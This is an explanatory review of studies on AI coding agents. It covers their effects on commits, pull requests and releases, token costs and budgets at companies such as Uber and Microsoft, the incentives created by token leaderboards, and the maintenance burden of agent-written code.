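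To find out when each developer adopted a tool, the economists linked public GitHub activity to confidential Microsoft records of who subscribed to and used Copilot. Other tools leave public traces. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, so a developer's first saved change to such a file counts as adoption. Codex labels its branches, and GitHub's agent opens pull requests from its own account.

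Developers who adopt an autonomous agent generally use interactive ones too. The economists therefore credited the work in agents' pull requests to autonomous agents, and any change in the developers' other work to interactive agents.

### Matching adopters with developers a year earlier

Suppose a developer adopts Claude Code on June 10, 2025. The economists look for people who opened a pull request on June 10, 2024 and never visibly adopted any of the tools. They pick the one whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was most similar to the adopter's. They divide each person's weekly output by that person's average for those 11 weeks. If the adopter goes from 3 commits a week to 9, and the match goes from 3 to 3.3, the ratios are 3 and 1.1, and the estimated effect is the difference, 190%.

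The match has to be active on the same date because developers tend to try new tools when they are busy. The comparison uses the previous year because, by 2025, many developers with no visible AI use were probably using it privately, and the few who weren't may have been less active to begin with.

With this method, anything else that changed between the two years can look like an effect of the tool. For example, if chatbots also got much better at answering programming questions in late 2025, the study's estimate of the effect of agents would include some of that help.

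### From lines of code to releases

The table gives the estimated change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Demirer and colleagues prefer this period because developers experiment a lot at first. In the first week with an interactive agent, commits rose by 259%.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
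| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3× |

The last column adds the three effects to a starting level of 1. The effects come from different developers, some measured three years apart, so no single group increased its code 17.3-fold. The figure for releases excludes autonomous agents because the economists couldn't separate an agent's contribution to a release from its user's. Without autonomous agents, the multiples would be 10.7 for lines of code and about 2.45 for commits, still far above the 1.3 for releases.

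The percentages are averages of each developer's change, so occasional programmers count as much as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%, which is the figure that matters to a company that employs both.

The gains were much larger among less active developers. Demirer and colleagues ranked developers by their earlier output, separately for each measure. In the top tenth, interactive agents raised commits by 12% and pull requests by 9%, while lines of code fell by 3% and releases hardly changed. Full-time professionals are probably more like this group than like the least active quarter, who had averaged less than one commit every two weeks.

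The weekly release count is the number of projects that published a release that week, among those the developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks. A developer who contributes to more projects can therefore have a higher count even if no project releases more often. Interactive agents raised the number of repositories people worked on by 26%, which could account for the whole 20% rise in releases.

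Other aspects of the count could make the effect look too small. It leaves out developers with no releases in the weeks before adoption, about 88% of the agent adopters, so it misses anyone who published a first release with an agent's help. It also counts a release with five new features the same as one with a single fix.

The increase in releases also varied by tool, from 29% among Claude Code adopters to about 1% for Copilot's agent mode and close to zero for interactive use of Codex. The study can't show whether this is because Claude Code was better or because it attracted more capable developers.

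The study doesn't include costs, so it can't be used to calculate a return. But its release figure can be used in Google's sample calculation, which assumes 12% more features. With 30% more, the extra features would bring in about $2.5 million instead of $990,000. That is much less than the $8.4 million investment, so the return would still depend on how the company values saved time.

### Checking the estimates

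Before adoption, the output of adopters and their matches followed similar trends on every measure, so it is unlikely that adopters were already increasing their output faster. But similar trends can't rule out another cause that begins in the same week as adoption, such as a new project for which the developer installs Claude Code.

To see how much this might matter, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two tools that don't use AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features, and Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. Both groups of adopters were far more active at first, but most of the increase soon disappeared. After 21 to 30 weeks, commits were 14% higher among GitHub Pro adopters, which could easily be chance, and 23% higher among Docker adopters.

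If the Docker effect comes entirely from people adopting tools when they are busy, the same bias might explain 23 percentage points of the 109% rise in commits with interactive agents. That would leave a rise of 86%, which is still large.

The study provides much weaker evidence that agents increase releases than that they increase commits. Releases rose by 12% among Docker adopters and 20% among users of interactive agents. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +18, so it could be zero. Subtracting the whole Docker effect probably underestimates the effect of agents, because Docker may itself help people release software, and some who adopted it in 2025 may also have been using coding agents.

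The economists also compare their autocomplete estimate, a 36% rise in commits, with the field experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which Copilot raised completed tasks by 26%. Demirer and Musolff worked on those experiments too. The economists consider the two results consistent, but the experiments counted pull requests, which rose by only 11% in the new study. For agents, the closest evidence from companies is Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms, where pull requests rose by 23%, about a third of the 65% rise in the new study.

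Company work may be different. Demirer and colleagues could see only public repositories. Their method found 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025, according to GitHub's internal data. The rest used it only in private repositories, where companies keep most of their code.

The estimates may also be too low for current agents. Among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its release, the effect on commits fell, levelled off, and then rose sharply when the model Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose model didn't change during the study, showed no such rise. This suggests that better models, rather than practice, caused the later gains. Several better models have come out since.

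### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users at all, so Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces for software.

| Marketplace | New apps per month earlier | New apps per month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
| Google Play Store | 42,000 (January 2025, after a long decline) | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |
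| SourceForge (mostly desktop software) | No acceleration | No acceleration |

The timing fits the spread of agents, although nobody knows which of these apps agents helped write. Some developers may also have entered the market because customers wanted apps with AI features.

The economists added up the use that each month's new apps on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores got in their first three months. They measured use by downloads on the Google and Chrome stores, and by the number of ratings on the Apple store, because Apple doesn't publish downloads. Between 2024 and 2025, total use stayed roughly level on the Apple and Google stores and continued to fall on the Chrome store.

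The economists offer two explanations. The extra apps may be worse, because AI makes an app easy to publish but doesn't do all the testing and refinement that people expect before they will use it. Alternatively, the apps may be just as good but harder to find, since search results and recommendations can show only so many. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but a company would need to know which is right to decide whether to put more effort into testing or advertising.

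A growing share of new apps had almost no users. On the Apple store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. On the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues think this rules out the possibility that people benefited by switching to new apps that suited them better, even if total use stayed the same.

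That conclusion seems too strong. If monthly launches on the Apple store doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings would still rise from 10,500 to 14,000. Some of those apps could be real improvements for their users. We would also expect a higher failure rate if agents make it easy enough to try ideas that will probably fail.

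The marketplaces are a useful check on the GitHub results, but they provide little evidence about software that companies build for their own staff or for a few large customers. The economists also had barely a year of app data from the period of widespread agent use, and successful products can take longer than that to attract users.

### Why more code can add so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of software production in which people at each stage combine the previous stage's output with their own effort. To turn commits into a pull request, for example, someone has to decide which changes belong together and whether they work.

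The value of extra code then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, a team needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, as a car factory needs one engine for each body. At very high values, more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. The economists estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor replacement for that effort.

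A version with one stage and equal weights shows what this means. The weights are only illustrative:

output = (0.5·X⁻³ + 0.5·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of code and H is human effort. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity.

| Code (X) | Human effort (H) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

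As X grows, X⁻³ approaches zero and output approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. So if human effort stays the same, even unlimited code raises output by only about 26%, and doubling the code provides most of that gain. But once there is plenty of code, doubling human effort almost doubles output. In a company like this, more time for reviewers and testers would raise output far more than a faster agent would.

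The weights that best fit the data are about 0.75 for the previous stage's output and 0.25 for human effort. The limit for a single stage is then higher, at 59%, but code goes through five stages between writing and release. Applied five times, the formula turns the 228% rise in lines from autocomplete into a 9.1% rise in releases. Unlimited code would raise releases by 9.5%, so in this model autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the gain possible from faster code writing alone.

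The model predicts that interactive agents would increase commits by 32% and pull requests by 20% if they only wrote code, but the measured increases were 109% and 65%. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help with later stages of development, and that the bottleneck is moving closer to release. If future agents can do more of the review and integration, growth in releases could begin to catch up with growth in code.

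The economists call their model "highly stylized", and the elasticity is a rough estimate. They fitted two numbers to five measurements of autocomplete and assumed that every stage works the same way.

The Docker results are a more specific reason for doubt, because the model fits them reasonably well even though Docker doesn't write code. Docker's adopters changed 183% more lines of code, from which the same formula predicts increases of 52%, 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the five later stages. The measured increases were 68%, 23%, 22%, 4% and 12%. People may be short of time for the later stages whatever makes them write more code. But the pattern could also come partly from the measures used. A developer who usually changes 50 lines a week can easily change 500 in a busy week, whereas the number of projects with a release can't rise nearly as much.

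Human bottlenecks remain a plausible explanation, because Chen and Stratton found more direct evidence of one in the slower code reviews at their firms.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Kwa is more optimistic about what extra code can achieve. In a July 2026 METR note, Kwa infers a more than twofold researcher uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

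Much of the difference comes from what people do with the time they save. The 26% limit assumes that human effort stays fixed, whereas Kwa lets researchers move time from coding to other work. If coding takes half the day and then becomes instant, a researcher can spend the whole day on everything else, so H doubles and output in the illustrative formula rises to 2.52 instead of 1.26. An uplift above 2 is therefore possible even with a low elasticity, as long as people can spend the freed time on the tasks that limit output. They may not be able to do so in a company where one person writes the code and another has to approve it.

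Kwa doubts that the elasticity at Anthropic is as low as 0.25. With that elasticity, an eightfold rise in code would, in his model, require coding to be about 270 times as fast as before and to take less than 2% of researchers' time. He thinks it more reasonable that coding is less than 23 times as fast and takes more than 17% of their time, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5.

This doesn't contradict Demirer and colleagues, because their elasticity is between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, while his is between coding and all of a researcher's other work.

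The GitHub data conflict more seriously with the assumption in Kwa's main calculation that new lines of code are as valuable as old ones. GitHub developers who adopted interactive agents changed 8.4 times as many lines, almost the same multiple as at Anthropic. If they had spent half their time coding, their uplift under Kwa's simplest formula would be √8.4, or 2.9, but their releases rose by only 20%.

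The comparison is unfair to Kwa in some ways. The GitHub figure is an average of individual percentages, many of them for people who rarely code, while Anthropic's compares total code per contributor. Anthropic's researchers also had newer models, and their work doesn't have to end in a public release to be useful. But a company whose code grows eightfold can't assume its useful output has grown 2.9-fold.

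Kwa tests some less favourable assumptions. If agents speed up unimportant code much more than important code, his estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, his rough central figure from METR's first trial, the estimate falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. He doubts that wordier code explains most of the growth, because code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level over two quarters in which AI was already writing most of the code.

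Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, disagrees with him about how much to infer from a single measure. Rush finds it plausible that an individual researcher has doubled their output. But he points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also questions which employees the average covers.

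Others have raised similar objections. In an October 2025 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because so much of that code would be easy to produce and of low value. One reader of Kwa's note commented that faster coding lets their team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

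Even if Kwa is right about researchers, AI development as a whole would speed up less, because it also depends on computing power. Under a formula he cites, a 2.83-fold researcher uplift makes overall progress 1.77 times as fast. This may explain why Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its acceleration from AI was "well short of" a doubling.

METR has since examined overall progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's main estimate, which Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. If the contributions add up, AI assistance alone would make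 progress 1.8 times as fast.

That is very close to Kwa's 1.77, but the agreement means little. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. A company couldn't calculate its return from the assessment alone, because faster progress on benchmarks doesn't show how much the extra research was worth or what it cost.

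## Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents and what the tokens cost

Companies keep most of their code in private repositories, which the GitHub study couldn't include. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers work in such repositories at Microsoft. In early 2026, tens of thousands of the company's engineers had access to one or both of two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Both take typed instructions in a terminal window. Engineers who adopted these tools merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise.

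All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and therefore sells one of the two tools. They disclose this and say they were under no explicit pressure.

### How the study arrived at 24%

The main comparison covers engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5, 2026. The researchers kept only those who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout, and dropped the most and least prolific. They then sampled engineers who never used either tool, randomly split them into ten groups and calculated each group's average daily output.

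A statistical model used 461 days of records to estimate how the adopters' output had moved with that of the ten groups. It then used the groups' output after the rollout to predict what the adopters would have merged without the tools. For example, if adopters had always merged 10% more than the others, and the others merged 0.50 pull requests a day after the rollout, the prediction for adopters would be 0.55. An actual figure of 0.68 would be 24% above that prediction.

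The estimated gain over the 115 days after the rollout was 24.0%, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April. That drop is small enough to be chance, so novelty probably doesn't explain the gain.

The main weakness is that engineers chose whether to adopt the tools. To check whether adopters were already pulling ahead, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. That is reassuring, but as in the GitHub study, something else may have changed when people adopted the tools. Non-adopters may also have spent more time reviewing the adopters' extra pull requests. If that slowed the non-adopters' work, the model underestimated what adopters would have done without the tools, and the 24% estimate is too high.

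Both groups already had other forms of Copilot, including an agent mode in the code editor. The 24% is therefore the gain from adding command-line agents to existing AI tools, among people keen enough to start in the first week.

### Heavy use and busy weeks

The researchers also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more days.

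Engineers who use an agent on more days may merge more pull requests for other reasons, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that everyone should use an agent every day. An engineer who takes two days off has fewer days to use an agent and less time to merge anything. An engineer with many small fixes to make may also use the agent daily and merge many pull requests, whether or not the agent speeds up each one.

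*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), an earlier Microsoft study, dealt with part of this problem by adjusting for the time engineers spent coding and in a web browser. It followed 16,223 engineers for 43 weeks. They completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks without it. Longer hours therefore don't seem to explain the whole pattern, although easier tasks still could.

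Merged pull requests rose by 25% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and by 11% in weeks when they used Claude Code. This is only weak evidence that Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own product, is better, because engineers weren't randomly assigned to a tool and two large divisions had much broader access to Claude Code than the rest. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that people used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI was better adapted to the way Microsoft works.

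### Why it isn't a 24% return

The study did not measure the value of the extra pull requests or the cost of the tools. If an engineer costs $176,000 a year, as in Google's sample calculation, and 24% more pull requests are worth 24% of that cost, the gain is $3,520 a month. The return would then be 604% if the engineer's tokens cost $500 a month and −30% if they cost $5,000.

Even $3,520 is probably too high. The estimate counts the whole salary as payment for pull requests, although engineers also design, plan and help colleagues. It also assumes additional pull requests are as valuable as earlier ones. One engineer in Microsoft's survey used the time to split a huge test project into five files, a change they would never have attempted before. Like METR's Cadillac tasks, that change may be worth much less than it would have cost by hand. Among the GitHub developers, releases rose much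 less than pull requests.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues give no token totals for Microsoft, so nobody can calculate a return from their paper. Their only token figures come from a Fortune article about Meta's leaderboard, whose top user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $1.4 million. The real cost was probably lower, because most of what an agent sends is text the model has recently processed, which vendors usually discount heavily.

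### Why agents use so many tokens

An agent works in rounds, and in each round it sends the model the whole conversation so far. If the conversation starts with B tokens and grows by a tokens per round, the total sent over n rounds is:

tokens sent = n × B + a × n(n − 1) / 2

If an agent sends 10,000 tokens in the first round and 2,000 more in each round than in the one before, it sends 108,000 tokens in the 50th round but 2.95 million in all. Over 100 rounds it sends 10.9 million, so doubling the number of rounds nearly quadruples the total.

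*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' token use on 500 real bug reports, using eight models. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code with several exchanges. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even after discounts for repeated text.

The cost of a particular job is hard to predict, and users pay even when the attempt fails. Each model attempted each problem four times, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

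Human judgments of difficulty were only a rough guide to token use. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task of over an hour. The models also underestimated their own costs. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) that this is the main obstacle to charging for agents by result. Until vendors can do that, customers bear the risk that an agent fails.

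### Uneven spending and broken budgets

In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) tracked 404 engineers for five weeks at JetBrains, which makes coding software. The heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of the tokens. If 99 engineers at another company spent an average of $1,000 a month in the same pattern, the top 33 would average about $2,370 and the rest about $315. Engineers' roles and teams explained almost none of the differences in token use, so a company can't easily forecast its bill from job titles.

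Spending also varies widely between companies. For *The Pulse*, Gergely spoke to developers at 15 companies. A games studio considered $200 a month per developer too expensive, while some developers at a financial technology company were spending $500 a day. At one small start-up, monthly spending per developer rose from $200 to $3,000 in six months.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents similar growth at a mid-sized software company that set no token limits and told its engineers to double their merged pull requests. According to internal records, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At the April rate, that is over $10,000 a year, compared with the $80 in Google's sample calculation.

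Uber ran out of money for such tools early in the year, after encouraging staff to use AI as much as possible. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, found it hard to connect the rising use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers.

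An overrun doesn't show that the money was wasted. As Willison (2026) points out, Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular these agents would become. Macdonald's remark is more worrying, though features are hard to count and some benefits may take longer to appear.

Uber has since limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, or $18,000 a year. In August, Neppalli Naga announced that the cost per token had fallen, thanks partly to better reuse of earlier text and different default models. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, notes that Neppalli Naga didn't say whether total computing use had gone up or down. Total use can easily rise as tokens get cheaper. Rogelberg cites a Bain brief in which token costs halved in a year while consumption grew by 450%, which implies that spending rose to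 2.75 times its earlier level.

Vendors have also been passing more of the cost on to customers. On June 1, GitHub began charging for Copilot by token use (GitHub, 2026). Before that, a quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost a customer the same, and GitHub absorbed much of the extra cost. A Business seat is still $19 a month, but that now buys $19 of credits, and companies decide whether to pay for more. Autocomplete is still included. If a company calculated its return under the old prices, the figure may now be too high for heavy users of agents.

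The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. It cites metered pricing and growing use by light users, among other reasons, but gives no figures to check the forecast against. A salary of $120,000 would be nearly 12 times the annual spending at the company that He and colleagues studied. Spending there grew 20-fold in nine months, so a further 12-fold rise is possible, but limits like Uber's would prevent it.

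Gartner (2026) also forecasts that the cost of each agent workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028. This forecast assumes that model prices will fall while the work becomes more complex, whereas in the salary forecast prices rise.

### The cost of a merged pull request

According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), GitHub's Copilot dashboard relates the cost of AI credits to payroll and to pull requests per month. Managers can now easily compare spending with output, and the obvious next step is to calculate the cost per pull request.

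*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes an automated system that merged over 1,000 pull requests at about $0.38 each, compared with $600–1,000 for a human engineer. The $0.38 covers only subscriptions and computing, while the human figure is based on an engineer's full cost. If someone paid $100 an hour spent six minutes on each pull request, that would add $10 to the cost of each one. The system also ran on flat-rate plans, so heavy use cost nothing extra.

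At the company with the doubling target, developers averaged 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, so Claude Code cost about $19 for each. But they would have written many of those without AI. The main estimate in He et al. is that AI raised output 1.46-fold, which means about 14 of the 44 were additional, at about $61 each. That is still far less than an engineer's time would cost, but the $61 excludes the cost of review, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

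An invented example shows how much it matters which costs are counted. Ten developers, who each cost $15,000 a month, together merge 200 pull requests a month. With an agent they merge 248, or 24% more, and each spend $1,000 a month on tokens. Senior staff outside the team, who cost $100 an hour, review each pull request. A review takes an hour without the agent and 75 minutes with it, because the changes are less familiar. Later rework, at the same hourly rate, averages one hour per pull request without the agent and three with it.

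| Costs included | Per pull request without the agent | Per pull request with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | $0 | $40 |
| Tokens and developers' pay | $750 | $645 |
| The above and outside review | $850 | $770 |
| The above and later rework | $950 | $1,070 |

The agent appears to cost almost nothing in the first row and saves 14% in the second, but it makes each pull request 13% more expensive in the last. The full cost is the same with or without the agent if rework with it takes 1.8 hours. If rework stays at one hour, the agent lowers the full cost by 8%. The company won't know for months which case applies, because the rework comes later.

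The cost of the 48 additional pull requests is more useful for deciding whether to use the agent. The developers' pay is the same with or without it, so only tokens, review and rework count. Each additional pull request costs about $538 if rework stays at one hour and $1,571 if it takes three. The agent pays for itself only if an additional pull request is worth more than it costs.

Agarwal and colleagues found other faults in this kind of ratio, using commits as their measure of output. In a week with twice their usual commits, engineers used about 1.2 times as many tokens, so the cost per commit fell by about 40% even if they used the agent no more skilfully. When a new model arrived, engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits.

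The ratio also counts the cost of research, planning and abandoned experiments but not their value. In a survey at JetBrains, technical staff had used coding agents for something other than coding in 89% of their evaluations. Some of that work, such as a prototype that leads a team to drop a bad idea, may be worth more than a commit.

### Rewarding people for using tokens

Some companies have rewarded token use directly. Besides the leaderboards at Meta and Uber, Agarwal and colleagues mention minimum monthly spending targets at Salesforce. One of Gergely's interviewees said performance reviews rated developers on how well they used AI, so everyone used it as much as they could. Gergely also describes developers who run agents only to improve their ranking.

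Token use would be a poor measure of output even if nobody cheated. JetBrains had no spending target, yet among weeks with similar numbers of commits, those at the 90th percentile of token use consumed at least 39 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. When engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits.

Suppose the extra use caused the 10% increase in commits, and that increase is worth 10% of an engineer's cost, or $1,467 a month at Google's rate. Doubling someone's spending from $200 to $400 would be an excellent investment, but doubling it from $3,000 to $6,000 would lose money. A leaderboard most strongly encourages more use among the people at the top, for whom another doubling costs the most.

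The argument for encouraging use is stronger for people who barely use the tools. At the company He and colleagues studied, gains grew as developers got more experience with AI, and light users gained nothing. A target might get light users past the early learning stage, though the pattern may instead arise because productive developers use AI more. To track adoption, Agarwal and colleagues suggest counting the engineers who use agents on most working days, which is harder to inflate by running one enormous job.

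Rewarding pull requests instead also has risks, but people don't always game such a measure. At the company with the doubling target, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work. Reviewers may have adjusted more than authors did, since the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%.

Meta has told engineers that it won't judge their impact by token counts, and Amazon has shut down a leaderboard. Uber has set caps instead, but caps mostly restrict the heaviest users, whose spending at JetBrains was the most closely tied to output. Agarwal and colleagues recommend first making each request cheaper, for instance by sending less text or using a smaller model for routine work. But in one experiment they cite, removing 38% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 7%, because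 the agent used extra rounds to recover the missing information.

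## Maintenance of agent-written code in real repositories

A company may not see the cost of later rework for months or years, but it can work out in advance how much extra upkeep it could afford.

### How much extra upkeep cancels the saving

Suppose a program takes B hours to build by hand and M hours a year to maintain, and a company uses it for T years. If agents cut the building time by a share s, they save sB hours. If upkeep then rises by a share r, it takes an extra rMT hours. The saving is gone when the two are equal:

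r = sB / (MT)

If a project takes 1,000 hours to build and agents cut that by 40%, they save 400 hours. If maintenance would normally take 200 hours a year, a 40% increase in maintenance time cancels that saving over five years, and a 20% increase cancels it over ten.

Token costs lower these limits. At Google's rate of $88 an hour, $5,000 of tokens costs as much as 57 hours of work, so the five-year limit falls from 40% to 34%.

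Agents may also reduce maintenance, which would add to the saving, either by writing code that needs fewer repairs or by making each repair quicker. Quicker repairs can largely make up for worse code. For example, if agent-written code needs 50% more repair work but agents cut the time for that work by 30%, total maintenance time rises by only 5% (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05).

The limits are tighter if, as Shore estimates, each month of coding needs ten days of maintenance in the first year and five in each later year. With 20 working days in a month, a 1,000-hour program would need 500 hours of maintenance in its first year and 250 in each later year. A 27% increase in maintenance would then cancel the 400-hour saving over five years, and a 15% increase would cancel it over ten.

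The formula covers a single program, whereas Shore models a team that uses its extra speed to write more code. He argues that if the team writes twice as much code, each piece must cost half as much to maintain as before, and if it writes three times as much, a third as much.

That condition keeps total upkeep at the level it would have been without agents, which is stricter than a company needs to break even. In Shore's own model, a team that doubles its output without making the code any easier to maintain stays ahead of a team without agents for more than three years. The team using agents also has the extra features, which may be worth their upkeep.

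His warning about dropping the agent later is harder to dismiss. The team loses the extra speed but still has to maintain the extra code. In the scenario where agents double both output and the upkeep of each piece of code, a team that drops its agent after two years ends up less productive than if it had never used one.

Shore also calculates costs for one scenario, in which a team adopts AI after three years. The cost of a day's work on something customers value drops from $1,678 to $1,059 at adoption, but within about nine months it is back at the level of a team without AI. By the end of the tenth year it is $11,992, compared with $6,183 without AI. These figures come from a spreadsheet, so they are only as accurate as its upkeep estimates.

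### Tracking upkeep inside a company

To check such forecasts, *Measuring AI's Unintended Consequences* (Shore, 2026) recommends tracking the "value-add percentage", the share of development time spent on work that brings value to the business, such as new features. Bug fixes, incidents and manual releases are necessary but don't count.

Shore used this measure without time sheets when he was a vice president of engineering. Managers checked in with each team twice a week and noted what it was working on and how many people were involved. Each piece of work took several days to several weeks and had one category, such as "bug" or "major initiative". He separates work that a team chooses, such as a clean-up to make later changes easier, from work it can't avoid, such as incidents and library updates. A rise in unavoidable work is the warning sign.

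Trends in this measure took three to six months to show up, and Shore needed a year to be confident that his own efforts to make changes cheaper had worked. He expects serious damage from AI to show up sooner, because it is easier to make code worse than to improve it. In the meantime, he suggests modelling several scenarios with different maintenance costs.

The value-add percentage can also mislead if agents speed up some work more than the rest. Say a team spends 700 hours a month on features and 300 on repairs. If agents halve the time for features and the team builds no more than before, the percentage falls from 70% to 54%, even though repairs still take 300 hours. A company should therefore track repair hours as well as the percentage.

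### How often people change agent-written files

Public projects record every change, so researchers can compare what happens to agent-written and human-written code after it is merged. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) follows 508 files that agents added to 100 popular GitHub projects and compares them with 508 files that people added to the same projects in the same period.

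The agent-written files came from AIDev, a public dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests that five coding agents made between December 2024 and July 2025. The researchers took at most ten agent-written files from each project so that a few large projects wouldn't dominate. They collected every later commit up to the end of January 2026, which gave each file at least six months of follow-up.

| | Agent-written files | Human-written files |
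|---|---|---|
| Later commits | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Commits that fixed bugs | 181 (11.7%) | 284 (16.8%) |
| Commits that added features | 336 (21.8%) | 256 (15.1%) |
| Commits that changed only documentation | 166 (10.8%) | 275 (16.2%) |
| Commits made by people | 1,284 (83%) | 1,576 (93%) |

Agent-written files received 9% fewer commits overall, and 16% fewer when excluding feature additions, which Shore doesn't count as maintenance. The gap was widest in the first month, when agent-written files typically received about half as many commits, and it narrowed from the fourth month onward.

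These results are evidence against the concern that agent-written code needs constant repair, but a file can go unchanged for several reasons. A file that formats prices may work correctly. Another may produce a report that no customer has asked for, so nobody has noticed its faults. A third may check customers' permissions in a way so hard to follow that developers build a workaround elsewhere instead of changing it. Sawada and colleagues accept that disuse and difficulty are possible explanations. A company could partly distinguish these cases by logging how often each file runs and asking developers which files they avoid.

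Developers may also give agents the easier files. The researchers didn't adjust for the importance or complexity of the files, and a settings page will probably need fewer fixes than payment code, whoever writes it. Six months is short compared with the five or ten years in the break-even example. Since the gap was already narrowing, agent-written files could eventually need as much maintenance as the others, or more.

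Sawada and colleagues interpret the large share of new features as a sign that agents' first versions often didn't meet all the requirements. They also point out that early adopters of agents may have been more interested in adding features than in maintenance. People may also have added features because they found the software useful.

Agents made 17% of the later commits to agent-written files and 7% of those to human-written files. The high share of human commits affects the return on investment because a developer's hour usually costs far more than the tokens for a small repair. Agents probably do more of this work now, since the models have improved and more projects use agents.

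### Technical debt after adoption

Technical debt is the future work a team creates when it chooses a quick solution over a well-designed one. For example, a developer might copy a tax calculation into three files instead of writing it once and sharing it. This saves an hour today, but when the tax rules change, someone has to find and edit all three copies.

Researchers can't observe this debt directly, so they look for signs of it. Static-analysis tools, which read code without running it, warn about likely problems, such as an error the code ignores. They also score complexity, which is higher when, for example, the code nests conditions inside one another.

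*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used these measures to study 806 GitHub projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated adoption from the first commit that touched a Cursor configuration file. They matched these projects with 1,380 others that had developed similarly over the previous six months but didn't adopt Cursor, and compared how much each group then changed.

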